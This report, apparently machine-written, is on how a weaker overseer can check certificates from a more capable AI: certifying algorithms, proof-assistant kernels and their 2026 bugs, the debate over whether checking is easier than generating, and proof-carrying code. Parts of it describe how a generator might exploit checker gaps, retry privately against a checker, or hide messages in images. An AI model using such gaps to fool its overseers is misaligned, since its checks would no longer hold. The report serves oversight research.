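# Checking certificates supplied by a more capable AI

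## What a certificate is and what the overseer must trust

A certificate is extra material that comes with an answer and lets someone check the answer without having to find it. Computer scientists have long used certificates to catch bugs in complicated software. Certificates are also one way to oversee an AI system that writes proofs, programs or plans its reviewers could not have written.

Suppose such a system reports that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and adds "83 × 97". The reviewer can confirm this by multiplying, without having to factor 8,051 herself. Without the hint, she might have tried dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 18 more primes before reaching 83, the first that works.

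The generator is the system that produces the answer. The overseer is the weaker party, human or machine, who must decide whether to accept that answer. In this example, the output is the verdict that 8,051 is "composite". The specification is the property that makes the verdict right, namely that the number equals a × b for two whole numbers greater than 1. The certificate is the pair 83 and 97. The checker is the procedure that the overseer runs. It confirms that both numbers exceed 1, multiplies them, compares the product with 8,051, and answers accept or reject. Without the first step, the checker would accept 1 × 7 as evidence that 7 is composite, and would do the same for every other prime.

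### Why a certificate proves anything

A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies a certificate with every output. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues knew of more than a hundred when they wrote *Certifying Algorithms* (2010). One of them extends Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 252 and 198, the generator returns 18, with 4 and −5 as the certificate. The overseer checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side of that equation, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

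Here the certificate does not simply restate the claim, as 83 × 97 did. A short argument has to connect the two. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, give the general form of that argument. Let x be the input, y the output and w the certificate. Write φ(x) for "x is a legitimate input", ψ(x, y) for the specification, and W(x, y, w) for the test that the checker performs. Somebody then has to prove, once, that

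φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y).

If the input is legitimate and the test succeeds, the output is correct. This holds however y and w were produced, because the formula does not include the generator.

McConnell and colleagues think a short checker is not enough and want the user to understand this argument too. But the overseer does not need to understand why a certificate always exists. For example, suppose we want to colour the points of a graph, a network of points joined by edges, so that every edge joins a red point to a blue one. This is impossible if the graph contains a closed loop with an odd number of edges, as anybody can see by trying to colour the points around the loop. It is harder to prove that every graph that can't be coloured this way contains such a loop, but the overseer does not need that proof.

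### Soundness and completeness

What she does need is soundness: the checker accepts no false claim, whatever certificate comes with it. What she can skip is completeness: every true claim in the intended range has some certificate that the checker accepts. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, put the two side by side, with V for the checker, π for the certificate and L for the set of true claims:

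- Soundness: if x is not in L, then V(x, π) = reject for all π.
- Completeness: if x is in L, then V(x, π) = accept for some π.

The words "for all π" cover certificates produced by a bug as well as those found by deliberately searching for something the checker would let through. In interactive proofs, where the overseer asks the generator random questions, soundness holds only up to a small probability of error.

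A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Rejecting a true claim makes a checker less useful, because the overseer loses a good proof or program, though she can ask for another certificate. A rejection doesn't show that the output was wrong. If the certificate that 8,051 is composite is the incorrect factorization 83 × 96, the checker rejects it, but 8,051 is still composite. Accepting a false claim is a safety problem, because the overseer then runs the program or builds on the theorem believing that somebody has verified it. Alkassar and colleagues therefore leave completeness unproved. If the generator sometimes fails to find a certificate, their user misses an acceptance but is not otherwise harmed.

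### Three ways of being weaker

An overseer may know exactly how to do a job and lack the machine for it. Woodcock and colleagues survey research on this situation. In their example a small device sends a matrix calculation to a server that it has no reason to trust, and needs the result back with a proof that is much cheaper to check than the calculation is to run. (How often checking is the cheaper job is in dispute.)

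She may also lack the skill or the knowledge. LEDA, a software library for graph problems, has a routine that pairs off as many neighbouring points of a graph as possible. The routine and its description fill fifteen pages, while the checker fits on one. A faster computer would not help a user who cannot follow the routine, but she can still read the checker.

The overseer may also lack time or access to the data. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Adams recounts in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that the referees, exhausted after five years, had found no error but would say only that they were "99% certain". Someone who queries a remote database cannot see the records behind the answer, however much time she has.

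A certificate can make up for one of these shortages without easing another. Hales later organised a formal version of his proof, in which software checks each step, and his team finished it in 2014 after about twenty person-years of work. The formal version spares a referee from judging the mathematics line by line, but it doesn't suit anyone short of computing power, because one part of it, some 23,000 inequalities, took around 5,000 hours of processing.

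### Proof assistants and program verifiers

Hales's team used proof assistants. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, the user states a theorem in a formal language and builds a proof that reduces to elementary logical steps. Users rarely write these steps themselves. High-level commands called tactics generate them, often by the thousand, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The main text of the Kepler proof expanded to about 1.3 billion steps. Tactics don't have to be free of bugs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce, as the guide *Trust* explains for Lean. The kernel does have to be correct, so designers keep it short. The kernel of HOL Light, the system used for most of the Kepler proof, had fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

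Some programmers write alternative kernels for the same logic. The Lean (2026) project names three besides its reference kernel. When two kernels disagree about a proof, one of them has a bug. Lean's public test of kernels, the Kernel Arena, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed.

To use a program verifier, the programmer writes down, next to each function, what must hold when it is called and what must hold when it returns. Usually she adds intermediate predicates, such as a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of a loop. The verifier then computes a set of logical formulas which, if true, imply that the program meets its specification, and passes them to an automatic solver. VCC, which Alkassar and colleagues ran on C code, uses the solver Z3; Dafny and Verus are similar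 tools. If the solver proves every formula, the verifier accepts the program. If the solver fails to prove one, the program may still be correct. A wrong invariant won't cause the verifier to accept an incorrect program, because the verifier checks the invariant too.

### The trusted base

The overseer can rely on an accepted certificate only if four things are correct: the checker, the specification, the underlying assumptions, and any translation between what people wrote and what the checker reads. These make up the trusted base, which does not include the generator.

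For 8,051, the overseer must trust little more than multiplication and the definition of "composite". But even a one-page checker can be wrong. LEDA's checker for the pairing problem never tested whether the proposed pairs were edges of the graph. Kurt Mehlhorn used to tell people that LEDA's checkers were simple programs and could be assumed correct. He, Alkassar and their colleagues found the error when they set out to prove it.

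*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes what an overseer must trust when she checks a Lean proof. Under the strictest procedure there, she writes the theorem's statement in her own file. A tool called comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, replays it through one or more kernels, and confirms that it proves her statement. She still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, on comparator, on the sandbox, on the absence of a bug common to all the kernels she used, and on her own statement of the theorem. A more ordinary precaution is to list the axioms behind a proof. The kernel accepts "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so any use of it appears in the list.

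Several of these items failed in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Lean's developers repaired a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let a malicious program get any theorem past the kernel, though not past comparator, according to the release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited another kernel bug, which also worked against comparator. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report on 28 July, according to their account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian. One independent kernel, nanoda, did not share this bug but had had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both,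 as the developers acknowledge in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean's editor to mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as valid. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a function that cuts up strings of text, not to Lean's kernel. The fault mattered because Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and accept the result, which brings the compiler into the trusted base.

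Anyone who runs a verified program, rather than just reading a theorem about it, has to trust the compiler and the supporting software. The post *who watches the watchers*, from April 2026, describes two bugs that affected lean-zip, a program for ZIP archives with a correctness proof in Lean. One was in Lean's runtime, the software on which the program runs, where a crafted 156-byte file could trigger an overflow. The other was in lean-zip's own code, which passed on a size field from the archive without validating it.

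### The specification and what the overseer wants

The specification is also part of the trusted base, but another kernel cannot catch a mistake in it. Even a perfect checker shows only that the output meets the specification, not that the specification captures what the overseer wants. Suppose she needs a number that is hard to factor, for an encryption key, but specifies only "composite". The checker would correctly accept 8,051, or 8,052 with the factorization 2 × 4,026, although both are too easy to factor for her purpose.

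Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, likewise separates two questions, whether something is really a derivation in the formal system and whether it derives the theorem that people claim. The second can take real work to answer in a large project. Adams points out that a formal statement uses defined terms, whose definitions use further defined terms, and an error in any of them means that the project has proved something else. Somebody could also introduce such an error on purpose. The guide *Adversarial inputs* gives the example of an adversary who redefines a term so deep in the chain of definitions that no referee will look there, which fools the human reader even though every step is logically valid. A specification can also be so weak that wrong outputs satisfy it.

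Facts about the world raise the same difficulty. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) uses a machine-learning system to score how well a product matches each element of a patent claim, then uses Lean to certify calculations on the scores. The paper compares the result to a formally verified calculator, which does the arithmetic correctly but leaves the user responsible for the numbers entered.

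Certifying algorithms were developed to guard against bugs, whose errors would slip through a gap in the checker only by accident. A capable AI system under pressure to get its work accepted might find such gaps, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lean's developers already group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones in their advice on checking. Reviewers who could redo the work themselves can notice when an accepted answer looks wrong. Once the work is beyond them, they must decide whether to accept it using only the certificate, the checker and the specification.

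This report examines that decision in eight cases. Five are short programs that halt, machine code that comes with a proof of its own safety, solvers' answers that a problem has no solution, verified programs whose specifications an AI wrote, and OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The other three are safety certificates for machines in the physical world, interactive proofs and debate, and solutions and research proposals written in ordinary prose.

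## Programs that halt: when checking is easier than generating

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking an answer is not, as a general rule, easier than finding one. Many people conclude that it is from examples like factoring, where multiplying 83 by 97 to check an answer is much easier than finding the factors of 8,051. Wentworth's counterexample is programs that halt, which means they eventually stop instead of running forever. Anybody can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello", but nobody can write a procedure that correctly decides whether any given program halts.

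It can be hard to tell whether even a short program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 11 and 17. A program of a dozen lines can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not such a sum. The program halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true, so a reviewer who could tell whether it halts would have settled the conjecture.

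Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. *Book Review and Highlights* (2014), an essay on the textbook *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, gives the argument in a few lines. Suppose we had such a procedure, D. We could use it to write a program, C, which takes the text of a program Q and uses D to check whether Q halts when given its own text as input. If D outputs "halts", C runs forever. If D outputs "runs forever", C halts. When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about C.

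Rice's theorem extends this result from halting to any property of what a program computes, such as "sorts every list correctly", as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

### Three tasks that people call verification

Much of the argument under Wentworth's post comes from the word "verify", which can mean any of these:

- deciding, for every possible program, whether it halts;
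- deciding whether one particular program halts;
- checking a proof, which somebody has supplied, that one particular program halts.

Turing proved only that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. For a particular program, the question can be as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, or it can be trivial. One commenter points out that a program with no loops and no functions that call themselves always halts, so a program that only prints "hello" must halt. Checking a supplied proof is routine in any sensible formal system, and another commenter guesses that the checking time may be nearly proportional to the proof's length.

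Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor shows what such a proof looks like. The program holds two whole numbers, a and b. While b is above zero, it replaces a with b, and b with the remainder of a divided by b. Starting from (252, 198), it passes through (198, 54), (54, 36) and (36, 18) and stops at (18, 0). To certify that the program always halts, the generator only has to tell the overseer to track b. She confirms that b never goes below zero and that every pass makes it smaller, because a remainder is always less than the divisor. A whole number can't keep decreasing without going below zero, so the loop must stop. This proves that the program halts for every pair of starting numbers, and she doesn't have to run it.

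Other programs need a cleverer choice of what to watch. One example holds two whole numbers, x and y. On each pass it subtracts 1 from y, unless y is already 0, in which case it subtracts 1 from x and sets y to whatever whole number the user types. It stops when x reaches 0. Nobody can say beforehand how many passes it will take, since that depends on what the user types, but it always halts. To prove this, we can order the pairs (x, y) as a dictionary orders words, by x first and then by y. Every pass moves to an earlier pair, and no sequence of pairs of whole numbers can keep moving earlier forever. An overseer might never have thought of this ordering, but she can check it in a minute.

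Harder programs need more elaborate orderings. Mathematicians measure these with ordinal numbers, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. *Can we know the Whole Truth?* (Panigrahy, 2010) connects proofs that a program halts on all inputs to these ordinals and to a tower of axiom systems.

The tower is necessary because no single proof system is enough. Given any sound proof system, we can list the programs that take a whole number, return a whole number, and provably halt on every input in that system. We can then write a new program that, given n, runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds 1 to the result. The new program halts on every input because every program on the list does. But for every n, its output on input n differs from the nth program's, so it isn't on the list. Any sound checker for "halts on every input" therefore rejects some programs that do halt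 on every input. This is acceptable because the overseer needs the checker to be sound, but doesn't need it to be complete.

### Christiano's reply, and the trouble with adversaries

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that an overseer does not have to judge borderline cases. Suppose she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a view about what "tall" means, so she can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if she asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, she can ask for another. Christiano also thinks people's confidence in checking comes from everyday delegation rather than the theory of computation. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction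 of the effort it took to commit.

Wentworth answered that this leaves out the adversary. The overseer's test has to work for any program she might receive, and a generator optimizing against her will look for one that fools both her and the test, so the program won't look borderline. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review.

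Suppose a program sets x to 1, subtracts 0.1 on each pass, and stops when x equals 0. In the arithmetic that most programming languages use by default, it never stops, because the computer stores 0.1 as a binary fraction that is very slightly off. After ten passes x is about 0.00000000000000014, so the test for zero fails and the program continues into the negative numbers. A reviewer who did the subtraction in her head would expect the program to stop after ten passes and would accept it, but she would see the problem at once if somebody told her to print x after the tenth pass.

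Christiano's case depends on how easily the overseer can do that. He agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because the defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But when somebody correctly reports a security flaw, others can usually confirm it easily, so an overseer can use AI systems to look for flaws. Alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but much better at judging whether a bug that a model has pointed out is real. Christiano's reply to the death sentence was that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. He thinks delegation requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

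He then asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, since people would have trouble recognising one. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when a lawyer has correctly identified a flaw in the other side's case. Another commenter objected that juries may go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them. Christiano said one could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. With software, whoever claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. He had looked at the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody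 explained them.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument for software, but it doesn't fully solve the overseer's problem. One commenter described an overseer who asks an AI system for flaws, fixes the one it reports, and asks again. She never learns that no flaws remain. If the system stops reporting flaws, that is evidence that none remain only if it would have found and reported any that did.

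A formal proof doesn't depend on anyone spotting the flaw. Under the rule "send back whatever isn't plainly fine", the overseer's own impression is the checker, and nobody has shown that it is sound. The argument about Euclid's method holds for every starting pair, no matter who supplied it. An adversary would attack the argument's assumptions. If the overseer's checker treats 0.1 as exactly one tenth, it will accept a proof that the subtraction program stops after ten passes. That proof would be valid, but for a different program from the one on her computer.

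### Why flaws have short witnesses

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions in a way that separates "there is a flaw" from "there is no flaw". They call a procedure fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the questions that a fast procedure can answer unaided. A question belongs to NP if every true "yes" has a short certificate, usually called a witness, that a fast procedure can check, and no false "yes" has one. It belongs to co-NP if the same is true of "no".

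Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number and runs for at most a thousand steps. If some input makes it crash, that input is the witness, and the overseer can check it by running the program on it. If no input makes it crash, she could confirm this by trying all 2⁶⁴ inputs, but at a billion a second that would take about 585 years. In logical terms, a single example can prove a claim that begins "there exists an input such that", as "there is a flaw" does, but not one that begins "for all inputs", as "there is no flaw" does.

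This is also why passing tests proves less than it may seem to. Sun, Barrett and Koyejo, in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, argue that no finite set of tests can separate correct code from code that is merely plausible. They want evaluators to ask instead for a machine-checkable proof that the code meets an explicit specification.

Claims that begin with "for all" can still have short proofs. The argument about Euclid's method took two lines and covered infinitely many inputs. But a short proof isn't guaranteed to exist every time. If every correct "no" answer to a question in NP had a short certificate, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most specialists believe they are different, though nobody has proved it.

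Some claims alternate between "there is" and "for all". "White can force a win in ten moves" means that there is a move for White such that, for all replies, there is a further move, and so on. A full certificate would have to list White's answer to every line of play. With 20 possible replies each time, ten rounds give about ten trillion lines. One commenter on Wentworth's post suspects that "is this plan the first half of a strategy to take over the world?" is a question of this sort.

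People who say that checking is easier than generating often have in mind the conjecture that P and NP differ. Wentworth points out that the conjecture supports their claim less than they want. NP is by definition the class of questions whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture compares checking with generating only where checking is already easy.

### Can checking always be made as easy as generating?

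One commenter thought that Wentworth had underestimated the conjecture. Wentworth's counterexample shows that generating can be easier than checking for one fixed way of checking. But suppose the overseer may choose any sound and complete proof system. Let A be an algorithm that, given a question, finds a proof in some system S₁ if there is one and otherwise outputs "nope". Define a new system, S₂, in which every certificate is blank. To check a claim in S₂, the overseer runs A and accepts if it finds a proof. S₂ is as sound and complete as S₁, and checking in S₂ is no harder than generating in S₁.

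The argument is correct, but it helps a weak overseer very little, because it assumes that she can run A herself. If she lacks the computing power, or has never seen the algorithm, the blank certificate is useless to her. The argument also doesn't cover halting in general, because Turing proved that no algorithm can find a proof of halting whenever a program halts and return "nope" whenever it doesn't. The same commenter called this part trivial. The interesting claim is that, for some problems, the overseer can quickly check an answer that nobody can quickly generate. Certificates are most useful for those problems.

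"Generating" also has two meanings here. In the argument about S₁ and S₂, the algorithm has to answer a question it is given, while in Wentworth's example the generator picks the program and can pick an easy one. Another commenter described the difference as finding a solution to a given problem versus finding a problem that has a given solution. For example, anyone can produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two large primes. A stranger who sees only the product has to factor it to check that claim, and no current method can do this for a number of several hundred digits. The person who multiplied the primes already has the certificate and can pass it on.

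More generally, a record of how somebody made an object can serve as a certificate. If a simple recipe makes the object from random choices, an overseer who has the recipe and the choices can repeat the process and check that she gets the same object. She also needs some reason to believe that the recipe produces only good objects. She has no such reason for a program that came out of a large neural network, even if she can rerun the network and get the same program.

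### Two overseers who are stuck without the witness

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes cases in which an overseer needs certificates even though she is more capable than the agent whose output she scores. She can still fail to judge the output, because the agent may have had thoughts while producing it that she did not have.

Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a complete Sudoku solution is trivial to check. But suppose the generator solves the whole puzzle and hands over only some of the squares, and the overseer wants to know whether they belong to a full solution. In a four-by-four version, every row, column and two-by-two corner box must contain 1, 2, 3 and 4. The generator fills in 1, 2, 3 at the start of the top row and a 4 at the end of the third row. No digit repeats, but the grid can't be completed because the last square of the top row has to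 be a 4 and its column already has one.

If that 4 is changed to a 1, a solution exists, and the generator can prove it by giving the rows 1234, 3412, 4321 and 2143. The overseer checks that they obey the rules and match the squares she received. If she solves an empty grid herself, her solution probably won't match those squares, so it won't show that they can be completed. A computer could search for a completion in moments on a grid this small, or even on an ordinary nine-by-nine one. No known method does so reliably in a reasonable time on grids many times larger, but checking a completed grid stays easy.

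In the other case, the overseer wants a picture of a cat that contains no hidden message. A digital picture typically stores three colour values for each pixel, and changing the last binary digit of each value makes no visible difference. A picture of a million pixels therefore has room for about 375 kilobytes of hidden text. If the generator encrypts the text first, it looks like the slight random noise that photographs have anyway. The overseer can't tell whether a picture contains a message, so she has to give both kinds the same score, which means either rewarding pictures with messages or failing to reward those without.

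Someone who knows that there is a hidden message can prove it by supplying the method and key that extract readable text. The key has to be much shorter than the text, since a key as long as the message can turn any noise into any text. To prove that there is no message, an honest generator would have to rule out every method and every key.

Arbital restates both cases with a one-way function O, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. In the version that resembles the Sudoku, the overseer wants a string y that equals O(111x) for some x, where 111x is a string that starts with three 1s. She can't tell whether y qualifies from y alone, but if she is also given x, she can apply O once and compare the result with y. In the version that resembles the cat picture, she wants a y that is not O(111x) for any short x. An honest generator would pick y at random and have no proof to show her,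 because only a bad y has a witness. A comment under the article makes the same distinction: the generator can justify its answer in the Sudoku case, but for the picture there is no short proof that it is good, only a proof that it is bad.

Arbital discusses letting the overseer watch the generator's thought process, but she would have to understand how the generator thinks. Making the generator choose y in a provably random way would help with that puzzle, but probably not with problems that look very different. In practice, engineers often change the task instead. A commenter on Wentworth's post mentions that most websites don't let users submit raw HTML, the code for web pages, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. They offer a simpler format, such as Markdown, which makes it much easier to keep harmful content out.

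### When a certificate is enough

These examples suggest five conditions under which an overseer can rely on a certificate for work that she couldn't have done herself.

1. A short certificate exists. The honest cat picture fails here. Whether a certificate is short also depends on the proof system: a step-by-step log of a program that counts down from 10¹⁰⁰ would never fit on any disk, but "the counter falls by one on each pass" fits on a line. (Solvers' proofs that a problem has no solution can run to enormous lengths.)
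2. The generator has the certificate and hands it over. Somebody who multiplies two primes and then loses them is no better placed than the overseer. An AI system might likewise write a correct program without having any proof that it is correct.
3. The overseer may reject whatever comes without a certificate. Christiano's reply depends on this.
4. The overseer fixes the specification before the generator starts.
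5. The checker withstands a generator that searches for its errors.

Wentworth's own example shows why the specification matters. Writing a program that halts is trivial because halting is the only requirement. If the overseer wanted a program that sorts her files, but the generator may decide afterwards what to prove, the generator can send a program that stops immediately, with a valid proof that it halts.

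The freedom to reject is of little use when the overseer needs a property that she can't check. In the discussion of his later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that one such property is enough to prevent delegating the alignment of an AI system. His argument is part of a longer dispute about delegating research.

A generator can also try again after each rejection. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one bad program in a hundred, and her mistakes are independent. If a generator sends her a hundred bad programs, the chance that she accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A generator with its own copy of the checker can test its attempts privately. If the checker accepts one bad certificate in a million, the generator can test ten million, expect about ten to pass, and show the overseer only one of those. An error rate that would be excellent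 against honest mistakes is therefore not enough here, because the checker must have no errors that the generator can find.

Linux lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into its kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program that never halted could hang the whole machine. In 2018 the kernel's check still rejected programs with loops, including many that would have halted. In *Halting problem*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, farnz (2018) suggested a way to accept more of them. Software outside the kernel would do the hard work of analysing the program and attach a simple proof, and the kernel would only have to check the proof.

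## Proof-carrying code: invariants from an untrusted programmer

Twenty-two years before that comment, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described a working system of this kind. The overseer is an operating system's kernel, and the generator is anyone who wants to run a program inside it. Such a program could read or overwrite the rest of the system's memory. A digital signature doesn't remove this danger, because it shows only who sent the program, not whether it is safe. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of George Necula's, mentions that a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and hid a vulnerability in it. Users who checked that their copy came from the official source would still have installed the vulnerability.

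Necula and Lee's alternative is proof-carrying code. The generator sends a formal proof of safety along with the program, and the kernel checks the proof once, before the program first runs.

### What the kernel publishes and what it checks

First, the kernel's designers publish a safety policy, which serves as the specification. It includes a precondition, a statement that the kernel guarantees is true whenever it starts the program, and may include a postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes. The policy also sets the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. Finally, it defines a procedure for turning any program into a formula, called its verification condition, which, if true, implies that the program is safe.

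The generator writes a program, computes its verification condition, proves that condition, and sends the kernel the machine code and the proof. The kernel recomputes the verification condition from the machine code it received and checks that the proof proves it. If it does, the kernel can run the program any number of times without further checks.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag and a data word. The user's program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. Suppose the program reads both words, adds 1 to the data, and writes the result back unless the tag is 0. To find the verification condition, we start at the end of the program and work backwards. Just before the write, the data word must be writable. Before the test of the tag, this is required only if the tag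 is not 0. Before the two reads, both words must also be readable. The verification condition is therefore:

precondition → (both words are readable, and if the tag is not 0, the data word is writable).

The precondition guarantees all of this, so the proof is short, and Necula and Lee's checker checked it in 1.4 milliseconds. If an attacker deletes the test of the tag, the kernel computes a different formula, which requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't prove that formula, and no other proof can, because the precondition doesn't guarantee it. If somebody alters both the program and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

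Necula and Lee justify this with a theorem they prove once. If a program's verification condition has a proof and the precondition holds at the start, the program never makes a forbidden read or write, and the postcondition holds if it finishes. As with certifying algorithms, the guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

The trusted base consists of the policy, the software that computes the formula, and a proof checker of about five pages of C code. Necula and Lee thought that programmers who distrusted their checker could easily write another. The rules of arithmetic must match the processor they used, the DEC Alpha, which keeps only the last 64 bits of a sum. Adding y to x and then subtracting y therefore returns x only if x fits into 64 bits, and their rule includes that condition. Without it, a proof could be valid for ordinary arithmetic but wrong for the Alpha.

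### Packet filters

The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from the network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Under Necula and Lee's policy, a filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forwards. The last rule excludes loops, so every filter halts. They wrote four filters by hand, instruction by instruction:

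| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code, proof and supporting data (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. Some of that gap is due to the theorem prover, which Necula and Lee call a toy. It sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a fact such as "a number above 0 is at least 0".

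Necula and Lee compared their proof-carrying filters with three other ways of running untrusted code, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network. The Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, was about ten times slower. Necula reports in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that filters written in Modula-3, a safe programming language, took about twice as long as the proof-carrying ones. The proof-carrying filters were about 25 per cent faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts extra checks into the machine code. That last comparison isn't quite like for like, because Necula and Lee let the fault-isolated filters read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory, however short the packet was.

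Checking the proof delays the start, so a filter has to run for a while before it saves time overall. The TCP filter needed 1,200 packets to overtake BPF, 10,500 to overtake Modula-3 and 28,000 to overtake fault isolation. At the observed network rate of a thousand packets a second, that is roughly one second, ten seconds and half a minute.

These programs are tiny, and Necula and Lee wrote them themselves. They warn that a proof can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if the program has a long series of "if" statements, though this hadn't happened in their examples.

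### A loop that sums an array

If we compute a verification condition by working backwards through a loop, we keep returning to the same instructions and never finish. The generator therefore has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start of every pass. The invariant divides the program into pieces without loops, and the overseer can treat each piece as a separate small program.

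Here is a program that adds up an array a of n numbers, which are in positions 0 to n − 1:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The precondition is that n is at least 0. The policy is that every read a[i] has i at least 0 and below n, so that the program never reads memory outside the array. Suppose the generator supplies the invariant "i lies between 0 and n", or 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The overseer has three things to check:

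1. **Entry.** The invariant is true when the program first reaches the loop. At that point i is 0, and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n follows from the precondition.
2. **Read.** If the invariant is true and the loop continues, the read is allowed. From 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, we get 0 ≤ i < n.
3. **Next pass.** If the invariant is true and the loop continues, the invariant is still true after i goes up by 1. Since i is a whole number below n, i + 1 is at most n, and it is certainly not negative.

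The three checks form a proof by induction. The entry check establishes the invariant for the first pass, the next-pass check extends it to every later pass, and the read check shows that each read is safe.

Now suppose the generator is careless or dishonest and supplies a different invariant:

| Invariant | Entry | Read | Next pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ i ≤ n | passes | passes | passes |
| i ≥ 0 | passes | passes | passes |
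| true | passes | fails | passes |
| false | fails | passes | passes |
| i = 0 | passes | passes | fails |

The invariant "true" is easy to establish, but it doesn't rule out i being −1, so the overseer can't show that the read is safe. With the invariant "false", the read check and the next-pass check both succeed because anything follows from a false statement, but the entry check fails because she can't prove "false" itself. The invariant "i = 0" fails the next-pass check because i becomes 1. The generator does have some choice among good invariants, since i ≥ 0 (second row) is enough for this policy.

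If the program is unsafe, no invariant will get it accepted. Suppose we change the loop's test from i < n to i ≤ n, so that the last pass reads a[n], just past the end of the array. An invariant that passes the entry and next-pass checks is true every time the program reaches the loop, including when i equals n. For the invariant to pass the read check as well, the overseer would have to deduce that i is below n from statements that are all true when i equals n, which is impossible.

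Necula and Lee tried their method on one real loop, a routine of 39 instructions that computes a checksum for internet packets. They had to write the invariant by hand. The complete package was 1,610 bytes, the check took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the kernel.

### Why the generator may choose the invariant but not the policy

Necula, in a textbook chapter also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, writes that the host must require invariants but can't trust them, since they come from the same source as the code. It can use them anyway, and the reason is easier to see if we write I(i) for the invariant:

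- Entry: n ≥ 0 → I(0)
- Read: I(i) and i < n → 0 ≤ i < n
- Next pass: I(i) and i < n → I(i + 1)

The invariant appears both on the left of an arrow, where the overseer may assume it, and on the right, where she needs a proof of it. If the generator makes the invariant stronger, there is more to assume but also more to prove, and weakening it has the opposite effect. The precondition n ≥ 0 appears only on the left, and the policy's requirement 0 ≤ i < n only on the right. A generator that could change these could make every proof easier by strengthening the precondition or weakening the requirement.

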